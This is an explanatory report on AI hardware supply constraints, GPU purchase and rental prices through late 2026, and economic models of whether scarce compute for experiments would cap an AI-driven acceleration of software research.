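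In 2025, AI chip designers could still get more advanced wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers, or roughly 400,000 out of 3.2 to 3.5 million. Most of the rest became chips for phones, personal computers and network equipment.

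That slack would disappear quickly if the four designers needed twice as many wafers every year and total output stayed the same. Their share would reach 24 percent in 2026, 48 percent in 2027 and 96 percent in 2028. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Rubin will use TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process.

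New factories take years to add supply. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Existing factories can't add supply immediately either, because they make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If a developer completed a human-level system tomorrow and offered any price for hardware, it could outbid other buyers, but the number of chips reaching the market over the next four months would hardly change.

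### Packaging

The finished processor then has to be joined to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that this capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That is nearly a fivefold increase in two years, so a bottleneck that looks severe can ease within a year or so if the equipment is available.

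Epoch AI estimates the designers' share of packaging in 2025 at above 90 percent for the year in one analysis, and at 80 to 85 percent once the shortage had eased in another. Either way, the designers have few other customers left to outbid, so further growth has to come from new packaging lines.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory became the main bottleneck during 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity, and all three have effectively sold out. American export controls shut most Chinese buyers out of the market at the end of 2024, but American chip designers soon bought the memory this freed up and wanted more. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 141 on the H200.

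Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. It also estimates that memory's share of this spending rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. These offers are good evidence that buyers expect the shortage to continue, since a company would not normally finance its supplier's factory to get through a shortage of a few months. A new memory factory also takes years to start producing. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and has been aiming for its first output in 2027.

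Memory makers can convert lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but Micron told investors in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as the same number of gigabytes of ordinary memory.

In August 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' plans pointed to revenue doubling in the next year, but that the company expected growth of about 70 percent because its suppliers could not keep up. Memory was the biggest constraint that Nvidia named. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, calculates that more than $100 billion of demand could go unmet. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion in the current fiscal year, so 70 percent growth would bring it to $699 billion and doubling to $822 billion, a gap of $123 billion.

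The true gap may be smaller, because customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need and Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as overwhelming. Kress also called memory prices "extreme" and expected them to keep rising. If Nvidia passes the increase on, part of the 70 percent revenue growth will come from higher prices rather than more compute.

The wait also varies widely between buyers. Some businesses that wanted their own machines faced delays of eight to twelve months. One reseller told Martin that Dell and others were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had bought stock in advance, could ship some models in about two weeks.

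### Data centers and electricity

Chips can't be used until there is a data center to run them in. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a large data center at $25 to $30 billion per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic cost somewhat more per gigawatt, at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Large sites usually take a year or more to build, but owners open them in stages. The New Carlisle site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, and had more than doubled that by mid-2026. Developers can also save time by reusing an existing building. SpaceXAI got the first part of Colossus 1 running in about four months by putting it in a disused factory.

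Electricity is harder to get quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. New power lines and grid connections often take several years. *The Crossover* (Scenarica, 2026) notes that some of the electrical equipment for a large site takes more than a year to make. Developers can avoid part of the wait by installing gas turbines on site, although turbines have waiting lists too.

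Predictions that electricity would soon slow AI have been premature so far. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post, argued that if a site with 2.5 million chips drawing 2.5 gigawatts took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only about 1.8-fold a year. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, partly because each chip has improved. OpenAI's total electrical capacity, spread over many sites, tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. But the largest site in mid-2026 was still less than half the size that the post considered, so the slowdown may still come, but later than the post predicted.

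Suppose the whole industry sells 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and each megawatt runs about 1,210 of them, the figure for Nvidia's GB200. Those chips would need about 27 gigawatts of new capacity, which would cost roughly $690 to $830 billion at S&P Global's prices.

### Money

That cost is close to what investors expect the industry to spend. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. FactSet (2026) expected the five big cloud companies to spend more than $690 billion: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

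Until recently these companies could pay for new data centers with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that their capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, was growing about 23 percent. If both trends held, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon was already close. Its operating cash flow rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion in the year to March, but the amount left after capital expenditure fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

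A company can keep building past that point. All five are profitable, and all except Oracle hold large cash reserves. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold bonds. But the gap between spending and cash flow would widen quickly. If both were $730 billion a year and kept growing at the same rates as now, two years later the companies would be spending $2.1 trillion a year and generating $1.1 trillion in cash. Investors would have to supply the remaining $1 trillion a year, and would probably do so only if AI revenue was growing very fast.

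Funding can change much faster than the physical limits on chip supply. Alphabet can raise $85 billion in far less time than anyone can build a factory, but investors can also lose confidence within weeks. Some demand for chips also depends on the sellers' own money. Martin describes Nvidia using its financial strength to turn AI companies' demand into sales, and that part of demand would shrink if Nvidia's income fell.

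### Continued growth or a slowdown

The compute added each year equals spending multiplied by compute per dollar. In 2025 the big cloud companies spent about 70 percent more than the year before, and the amount of compute added grew 2.7-fold, so compute per dollar appears to have risen about 60 percent. That is faster than the historical rate of about 30 percent a year that Epoch AI uses. The difference may come from a better generation of chips, or from companies spending a larger share of their budgets on AI hardware.

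If spending rises another 70 percent, additions will grow between 2.2-fold and 2.7-fold, depending on which figure for compute per dollar holds. Nvidia's forecast for the next year implies a similar range, unless higher prices account for too much of its revenue growth. Demand seems unlikely to limit growth in the near term. Epoch AI found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate tokens was growing about 3.4-fold. Rapid growth therefore looks fairly secure for the next year or two.

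Beyond that, the case for a slowdown is stronger. Some of the recent growth came from AI using a larger share of existing resources, such as packaging lines, memory factories and the cloud companies' cash. AI chip designers now have most of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and the cloud companies have committed nearly all of their cash flow. Wafers can still shift from phones to AI chips, but once most of them have, the supply of AI chips will grow only as fast as the world builds new factories.

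Once the leading developers have taken most of the chips that other users can give up, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the amount the industry adds each year also quadruples. Spending would then have to triple annually if compute per dollar improves 30 percent a year, or grow 2.5-fold if it improves as fast as it appears to have done in 2025. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1 percent of the world's annual output, yearly spending on AI chips and data centers would reach $6 to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

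The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but AI that could do most skilled work might bring about that acceleration, and might also help build chip factories faster. The argument therefore rules out continued fourfold growth only in an economy like today's.

*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, reaches a similar view by looking at the largest training systems. It estimates that their raw compute is growing about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so developers must be spending about 2.5 times as much on the largest system each year as they did the year before. If their budgets stopped growing, the largest system's compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year.

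Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop in that case. Developers would keep adding chips on a flat budget, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models on the hardware they already had.

### Projections to 2030

Published projections mostly extend a trend. Epoch AI's May 2026 projection estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate with one particular model through 2032. It assumes 3.4-fold growth every year and doesn't account for shortages of memory, power or money. AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, assumed growth of about 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but sales have outpaced that forecast.

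The table below starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and applies four simple assumptions. The last two rows follow the current trend through 2027, because the makers have already planned most of the memory for that period. After 2027, compute per dollar improves 30 percent a year in both rows. Spending stays flat in one and grows 23 percent a year in the other, matching the recent growth of the cloud companies' cash flow.

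| Assumption | Total sold by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Growth during 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.4-fold a year | 231 million | 786 million | 9.1 billion | 3.4-fold |
| Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 137 million | 345 million | 2.2 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Spending grows 23% a year after 2027 | 137 million | 270 million | 824 million | 1.7-fold |
| Spending stays flat after 2027 | 137 million | 245 million | 569 million | 1.5-fold |

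Even the second row is hard to believe without a transformed economy. If spending is about $1 trillion in 2026, it would have to reach $6 to $14 trillion in 2030, depending on how fast compute per dollar improves. Suppose each year's chips do a third more computing per watt, roughly the yearly improvement from the H100 to the GB200. The 2.2 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 550 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States today. The first row would take several times as much.

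The lower two rows are better guides for an economy that grows at an ordinary pace, although investors could fund faster growth for a year or two after 2027 if AI revenue kept rising. A financial crash or a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, could push the total well below the figure in the last row.

If spending on AI chips stopped growing after 2027, a developer that built human-level AI later would probably start with more copies of it but would have to rely much more on better software to add to them. At the end of 2027, the world would have about 137 million H100-equivalents, and on the current trend that stock would double in about nine months. At the end of 2030, after three years of flat spending, the world would have four times as many, but doubling the stock would take just over two years.

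## What chips cost to buy and to rent

The lower projections to 2030 assume that a dollar spent on buying chips gets about 30 percent more compute each year. Developers also rent many chips, and rents for older ones rose for much of 2026 even though newer, better chips were coming onto the market.

### What each price measures

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, usually in FLOP/s per dollar. It improves when engineers get more computing power for the same money, so it mostly measures technical progress. It can improve steadily during a severe shortage, because a customer that gets only half the chips it ordered may still get more compute per dollar.

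Rent is the hourly price of using a particular chip. The chip hardly changes as it ages, so changes in its rent come from the market. The rent on an H100, for example, normally falls as newer chips do the same work for less. If new chips offer 30 percent more compute per dollar every year, the rent on an old one has to fall about 23 percent a year to stay competitive (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77). A much faster fall suggests a glut. A rise means that demand is outrunning supply and customers are renting old chips because they can't get enough new ones. Used car prices rose in 2021 for the same reason, when carmakers couldn't build enough new cars.

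Scarcity also raises purchase prices, because sellers can charge more. Memory prices rose sharply in January 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that makers of AI servers raised prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. A dollar then bought less compute, even though the chips were no worse. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which also made chips harder to rent.

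### The long trend in price-performance

Early forecasters of human-level AI relied on Moore's law, which they often loosely interpreted as a doubling of computing power per dollar every two years, or growth of 41 percent a year. But Moore's law is about transistors, and computing power per dollar doesn't necessarily grow as fast.

Epoch AI checked this with data on 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Among GPUs that researchers typically used for machine learning, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, very close to the loose version of Moore's law. Among the top GPUs at any given time, it doubled every 2.95 years, or grew about 26 percent a year. Both rates are far slower than "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2018 that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, but he was talking about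 speed alone, and faster chips also cost more.

The 30 percent figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes a series of this kind, which divides each GPU's speed by its inflation-adjusted launch price. The series includes only GPUs that developers have used to train notable AI models or that makers designed for machine learning. Launch prices leave out later discounts and markups, and every chip counts equally, regardless of how many were sold.

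A newer estimate from Epoch AI fixes the second problem by weighting each chip by sales. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates

Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

This average grew about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 36 to 66 percent. Price-performance improved only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The series covers three years and only one change of generation, so it is weak evidence about the next decade. The growth rate also depends on how the trend is calculated. Comparing only the endpoints gives about 40 percent a year, since the average at the end of 2025 was 2.5 times its level in early 2023.

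### Number formats and memory speed

A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 4-bit speed therefore overstates progress about fourfold. Epoch AI's newer series corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, which gives the H100 the same score in either format. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar.

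The correction does not remove the whole effect. Epoch AI credits a dollar spent on a GB300 with 2.33 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100 at $26,000. A GB300 costs about $43,000, so this ratio treats it as equal to 3.9 H100s, yet it does only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The difference seems to come from the GB300's exceptionally fast 4-bit arithmetic, which helps only models that still work well at such low precision. In 8-bit operations, a GB300 provides about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Recalculating the average for all chips using 8-bit performance gives a 2.1-fold improvement between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or 30 percent a year between the endpoints. The older figure may therefore still be better for work that needs 8 bits or more.

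These estimates all measure arithmetic, but chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. The P100 could read about 0.73 terabytes a second from memory, and the GB300 can read about 8. That is 11 times the speed for 5.5 times the price, so memory speed per dollar only doubled in nine years.

Comparing chips by arithmetic performance per dollar can be misleading. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its arithmetic capacity to satisfy American export rules, and it offers only about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it much better at running trained models than one would expect from that figure. Customers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, although many of them had few alternatives.

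Price-performance also depends on who is buying. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside customer would not get as large an advantage over the H100.

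### What a fixed budget buys after five years

A developer that spends $1 billion on H100s at $26,000 each, not counting servers and buildings, gets about 38,000 chips. If price-performance improves 30 percent a year, the same sum buys about 3.7 times as much compute (1.3^5) five years later.

| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Compute after five years | H100-equivalents for $1 billion |
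|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | Top GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 3.2 times | 125,000 |
| 30% | Rahman | 3.7 times | 143,000 |
| 41% | Doubling every two years | 5.7 times | 218,000 |
| 49% | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7.3 times | 282,000 |

If one copy of a human-level system needed all of the first 38,000 chips, the same budget five years later would buy enough compute for three copies if performance per dollar grew 30 percent a year, or seven if it grew 49 percent. If software cut the compute needed per copy fourfold every year, the original chips could run 1,024 copies after the same five years. Cheaper hardware alone would therefore relieve a shortage very slowly, and a developer in a hurry would need better software or a much larger budget.

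### Rents on an ageing chip

The H100 is the best chip for tracking rental prices because it has been on the market since 2022. The table gives hourly prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract range covers the middle half of the market by price. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a commitment.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand | SemiAnalysis composite index |
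|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the contract range fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or about 21 percent a year. That is close to the 23 percent that ordinary technical progress would produce. The midpoint then rose 41 percent in six months, to $2.40 by April 2026, even though the chip was more than three years old and many people had expected the price to fall faster as Blackwell chips arrived.

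In the spring, finding any chips was often a bigger problem than their price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. Buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The large AI developers also renewed their contracts for old clusters, which kept those chips off the market. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it has some stake in an exciting market, but its price series had shown the long decline just as clearly.

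Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the asking price of a refurbished server with eight H100s at $246,000, or $30,750 per GPU. That is 76 percent of the price of a new server. A GPU rented out around the clock at $2.74 an hour earns about $24,000 a year, so it would pay back its price in about 15 months, before electricity and other running costs. At the October 2025 rate of $1.70, that would take 25 months. Few owners scrap a machine that earns its price back so quickly, which is one reason old chips stay in use.

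Rents rose unevenly. The index company Ornn recorded a peak of $2.94 for the H100 on May 25, then a drop of 3 to 9 percent, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). By autumn rents were rising again, and Ornn's index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, reached about $9.95 on November 8.

### Why the rental indexes disagree

No central exchange sets GPU rental prices. On October 16, 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised rate that week was $3.53, or 29 percent higher (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

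Advertised prices are easy to collect, but customers may not be paying them. Large customers negotiate, and a provider with nothing left to rent can leave its old price on its website for months. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually hold on-demand prices constant while the share of chips in use varies. They change the price only when too many machines are idle or all of them are rented. A shortage therefore appears first as a "sold out" notice, which is not reflected in average prices.

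Completed deals avoid this problem, but buyers and sellers usually keep the terms private, so the deals an index company can see may be unrepresentative. Ornn builds its index entirely from completed deals. In *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, Chowdhry (2026) reports that the owner of the New York Stock Exchange plans to offer futures based on this index, which would let a developer fix part of its costs in advance.

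Contract length matters as much. Most of the money in this market is in contracts of six months or more, and the largest AI developers sign for four or five years. Spot customers, who accept that the provider may take the machine back at short notice, normally pay less than on-demand customers, but in a shortage they may pay far more than contract customers. In early 2026, customers were competing to rent B200s from Amazon at a spot price of $14 an hour, while SemiAnalysis' composite price for the same chip was $3.68 an hour in April.

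The composite combines many of these prices and gives the most weight to the largest clouds. For the H100, it stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March, even though there was a shortage and the one-year contract price rose 38 percent.

An index's reported price also depends on how it averages quotes. In a draft method for its *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index*, CF Benchmarks (2026) proposes averaging advertised on-demand prices from smaller specialist clouds, with no provider given more than 25 percent of the weight. Suppose one marketplace posts 60 of 100 quotes at $2 and fourteen other firms post the remaining 40 at $3. The simple average is $2.40, but the capped average is $2.75. The method would also drop a provider whose average price moves more than 33 percent between hourly readings, and readmit it once its price is within 30 percent of the median. This rule would exclude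 typing errors, but also a genuine 35 percent cut by a provider that had been charging the median price, until cuts by other providers brought the median down.

### The November fall

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within a few weeks. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to about 35 percent and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times.

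A longer Chinese account, by SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, gives the prices. SpaceX had been charging small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour and now charged $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google paid for large orders. It was offering the H200s to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent less than the going rate. Ornn's measures had also fallen by Monday, November 23:

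- The B200 was down 8.8 percent from its November 8 peak, to $9.07.
- The H200 was down 16 percent from its November 11 peak, to $6.53.
- The B300 was down 24 percent from its mid-October peak, to $10.87.

Five days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85, and reported weekly gains for the H100 and H200. If these prices are comparable with Ornn's, the B200 had already recovered about half of its loss.

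Some of these prices are hard to reconcile. An H200 cost $6.53 in November, while an H100 cost $2.74 in October, though the two chips have the same arithmetic speed and the H200 just has more and faster memory. Agents need a lot of memory, which may explain some of the gap, but the two figures probably describe different kinds of deals. Changes within one index are more trustworthy than comparisons between indexes.

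### An end to scarcity, a pause or a change of tenants

The market loosened in November. The H200's rent dropped 16 percent in less than two weeks, whereas ordinary ageing, at 23 percent a year, should lower a chip's rent by only about 1 percent in two weeks.

The market loosened from a very high level, however. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so SpaceX's reduced price is $4 to $4.80 per H100-equivalent hour. Meta was paying about $1.34 on long contracts in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX's cut also only brought small customers down to the price bulk customers were already paying, and nothing in the reports indicates that it reduced the bulk price. SpaceX had its own reasons to cut prices first, since it rents on short contracts and expects a large delivery of Nvidia's next chips in 2027.

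Much of the new supply consists of existing chips changing hands. The 50,000 H200s are about 0.3 percent of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic was giving them up while its larger deal with SpaceX was still expanding, so it was probably replacing old chips with new ones. New curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may be forcing those companies out of the market. Parekh (2026) argues in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that the curbs could free capacity for American developers in the short term.

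Companies that rented too many chips are also adding to the supply. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on their servers. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report and adds that chips often sit idle between training runs. Customers who over-ordered because they expected rationing all have spare capacity to sell once they stop worrying about it. Some of the spring's demand was therefore probably for chips that customers didn't need.

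There had been a similar scare in November 2025, when the investor Tunguz (2026) found that a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than an H200 after a surge in supply. The gap widened to $1.80 in 2026 as demand caught up. New chips arrive in large batches, and customers take months to find uses for them, so brief gluts are likely even in a market where chips are usually scarce.

The best evidence for a more lasting change is that growth in spending on models has slowed. In November, paid use of large models, measured in tokens, rose 79 percent, but the average price fell 39 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending therefore rose only 8 percent, compared with 40 percent in October. Developers pay for chips out of revenue, so if revenue stalls they will have to bid less for them, however many tokens people want. Faisal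 also mentions that rents on multi-year contracts are sliding. That is more worrying for chip owners than a drop in spot prices, because a multi-year rent reflects what the customer expects chips to be worth over the whole contract.

November looks like a pause in which many chips moved from one renter to another. The evidence covers only a few weeks, so that judgement could easily be wrong. If scarcity were really ending, rents on long contracts would fall much faster than 23 percent a year for several quarters, and the leading developers would turn down new chips as well as old ones. In August, Nvidia still expected demand to exceed its supply.

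Even a temporary easing of the chip shortage matters to a developer that suddenly needs to run more copies of its AI. In March 2026 it would have struggled to rent 64 H100s at short notice. In early 2027 it could rent 50,000 H200s from a single provider for about $2.2 billion a year, if nobody else had rented them first. At the ratio of digital workers to compute in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, those chips could run about 700,000 digital workers.

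## Whether too little compute for experiments would stall AI research

Fifty thousand rented H200s could run hundreds of thousands of digital workers, but if those workers did AI research, they would soon need more chips to test their ideas. A developer that gained a million AI researchers but no new chips might therefore leave them waiting for results. Reducing the compute needed to run each copy would not necessarily help, because experiments would be the bottleneck.

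### The production model and its ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AIs. All three start at 1, their present level. The weight a measures how much progress initially depends on compute, and r determines how easily labour can replace compute.

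The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If it is above 1 (r is positive), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, in the way that a kitchen with one oven gains a lot from a second cook but almost nothing from a twentieth.

Suppose that K stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, so Y can never exceed

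a^(1/r)

If a is 0.5, this ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2 when r is −1, 0.5^(−2) = 4 when r is −0.5, and 0.5^(−5) = 32 when r is −0.2. The case where r is −1 is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, where infinitely fast thinking only halves the total time. When r is closer to zero, researchers can partly make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. When r is exactly zero, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has no ceiling.

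| r | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on a, compute's weight. If a is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at r = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so if a developer's chips for experiments grow 2.5-fold a year, a ceiling of 4 becomes 10 after one year. A developer at the ceiling could therefore speed up its research only as fast as it got more hardware, as predicted in the scarcity argument.

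Researchers at Epoch AI used this model to argue that a software intelligence explosion would fizzle. They took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which implies an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling just under 6. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15. The corresponding ceilings range from about 2 to 100, so the model's conclusion depends almost entirely on which estimate is used.

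### How developers divide their compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figures were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because chips are idle more often between short runs and failed jobs.

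Serving customers takes the other large portion of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers and given those chips to its researchers, it would have had about two-thirds more compute for research. That would raise a ceiling of 4 to 6.6, but only once, and Anthropic would lose all its revenue. Even this may be too optimistic, because some inference runs on machines that cloud companies control, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign those to research.

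AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run their experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. In October Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Six more doublings would take the median to $38,000 a day, so spending can't keep growing this fast for long. If r is negative, a developer should also give a growing share of its chips to experiments as AI researchers become cheaper to run, because extra researchers add less and less.

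In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. Its researchers evidently had a backlog of experiments worth running, which fits the definition of compute scarcity, but the figures don't measure how much the extra experiments contributed.

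### Estimates from four developers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, instead of using an estimate from factories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of 2 would mean that a 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages raised compute per employee by 2 percent.

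Their baseline estimate, which counts compute in FLOP, is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are substitutes. The price of compute fell steeply over the decade, yet developers spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If the two were complements, developers would have bought only a little more compute as it got cheaper, and its share of spending would have fallen.

The alternative is to count near-frontier experiments, each of which uses compute in proportion to the developer's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as expected if labour can't easily replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which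 would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

With a at 0.5 and an elasticity of 2.58, a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress about 330-fold, but with an elasticity of zero it would not speed up progress at all. Whitfill and Wu also show that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, growth can be explosive only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

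The data are weak. There are only 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the chips each company used had to be guessed. The roughest assumption is that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on the rest of its research as on final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

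A wrong ratio would barely affect the estimate if it were constant, because the regression absorbs any fixed factor. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that by holding it constant, they assumed each developer could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. In the second version, that number is supposed to respond to prices. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the developers hired people.

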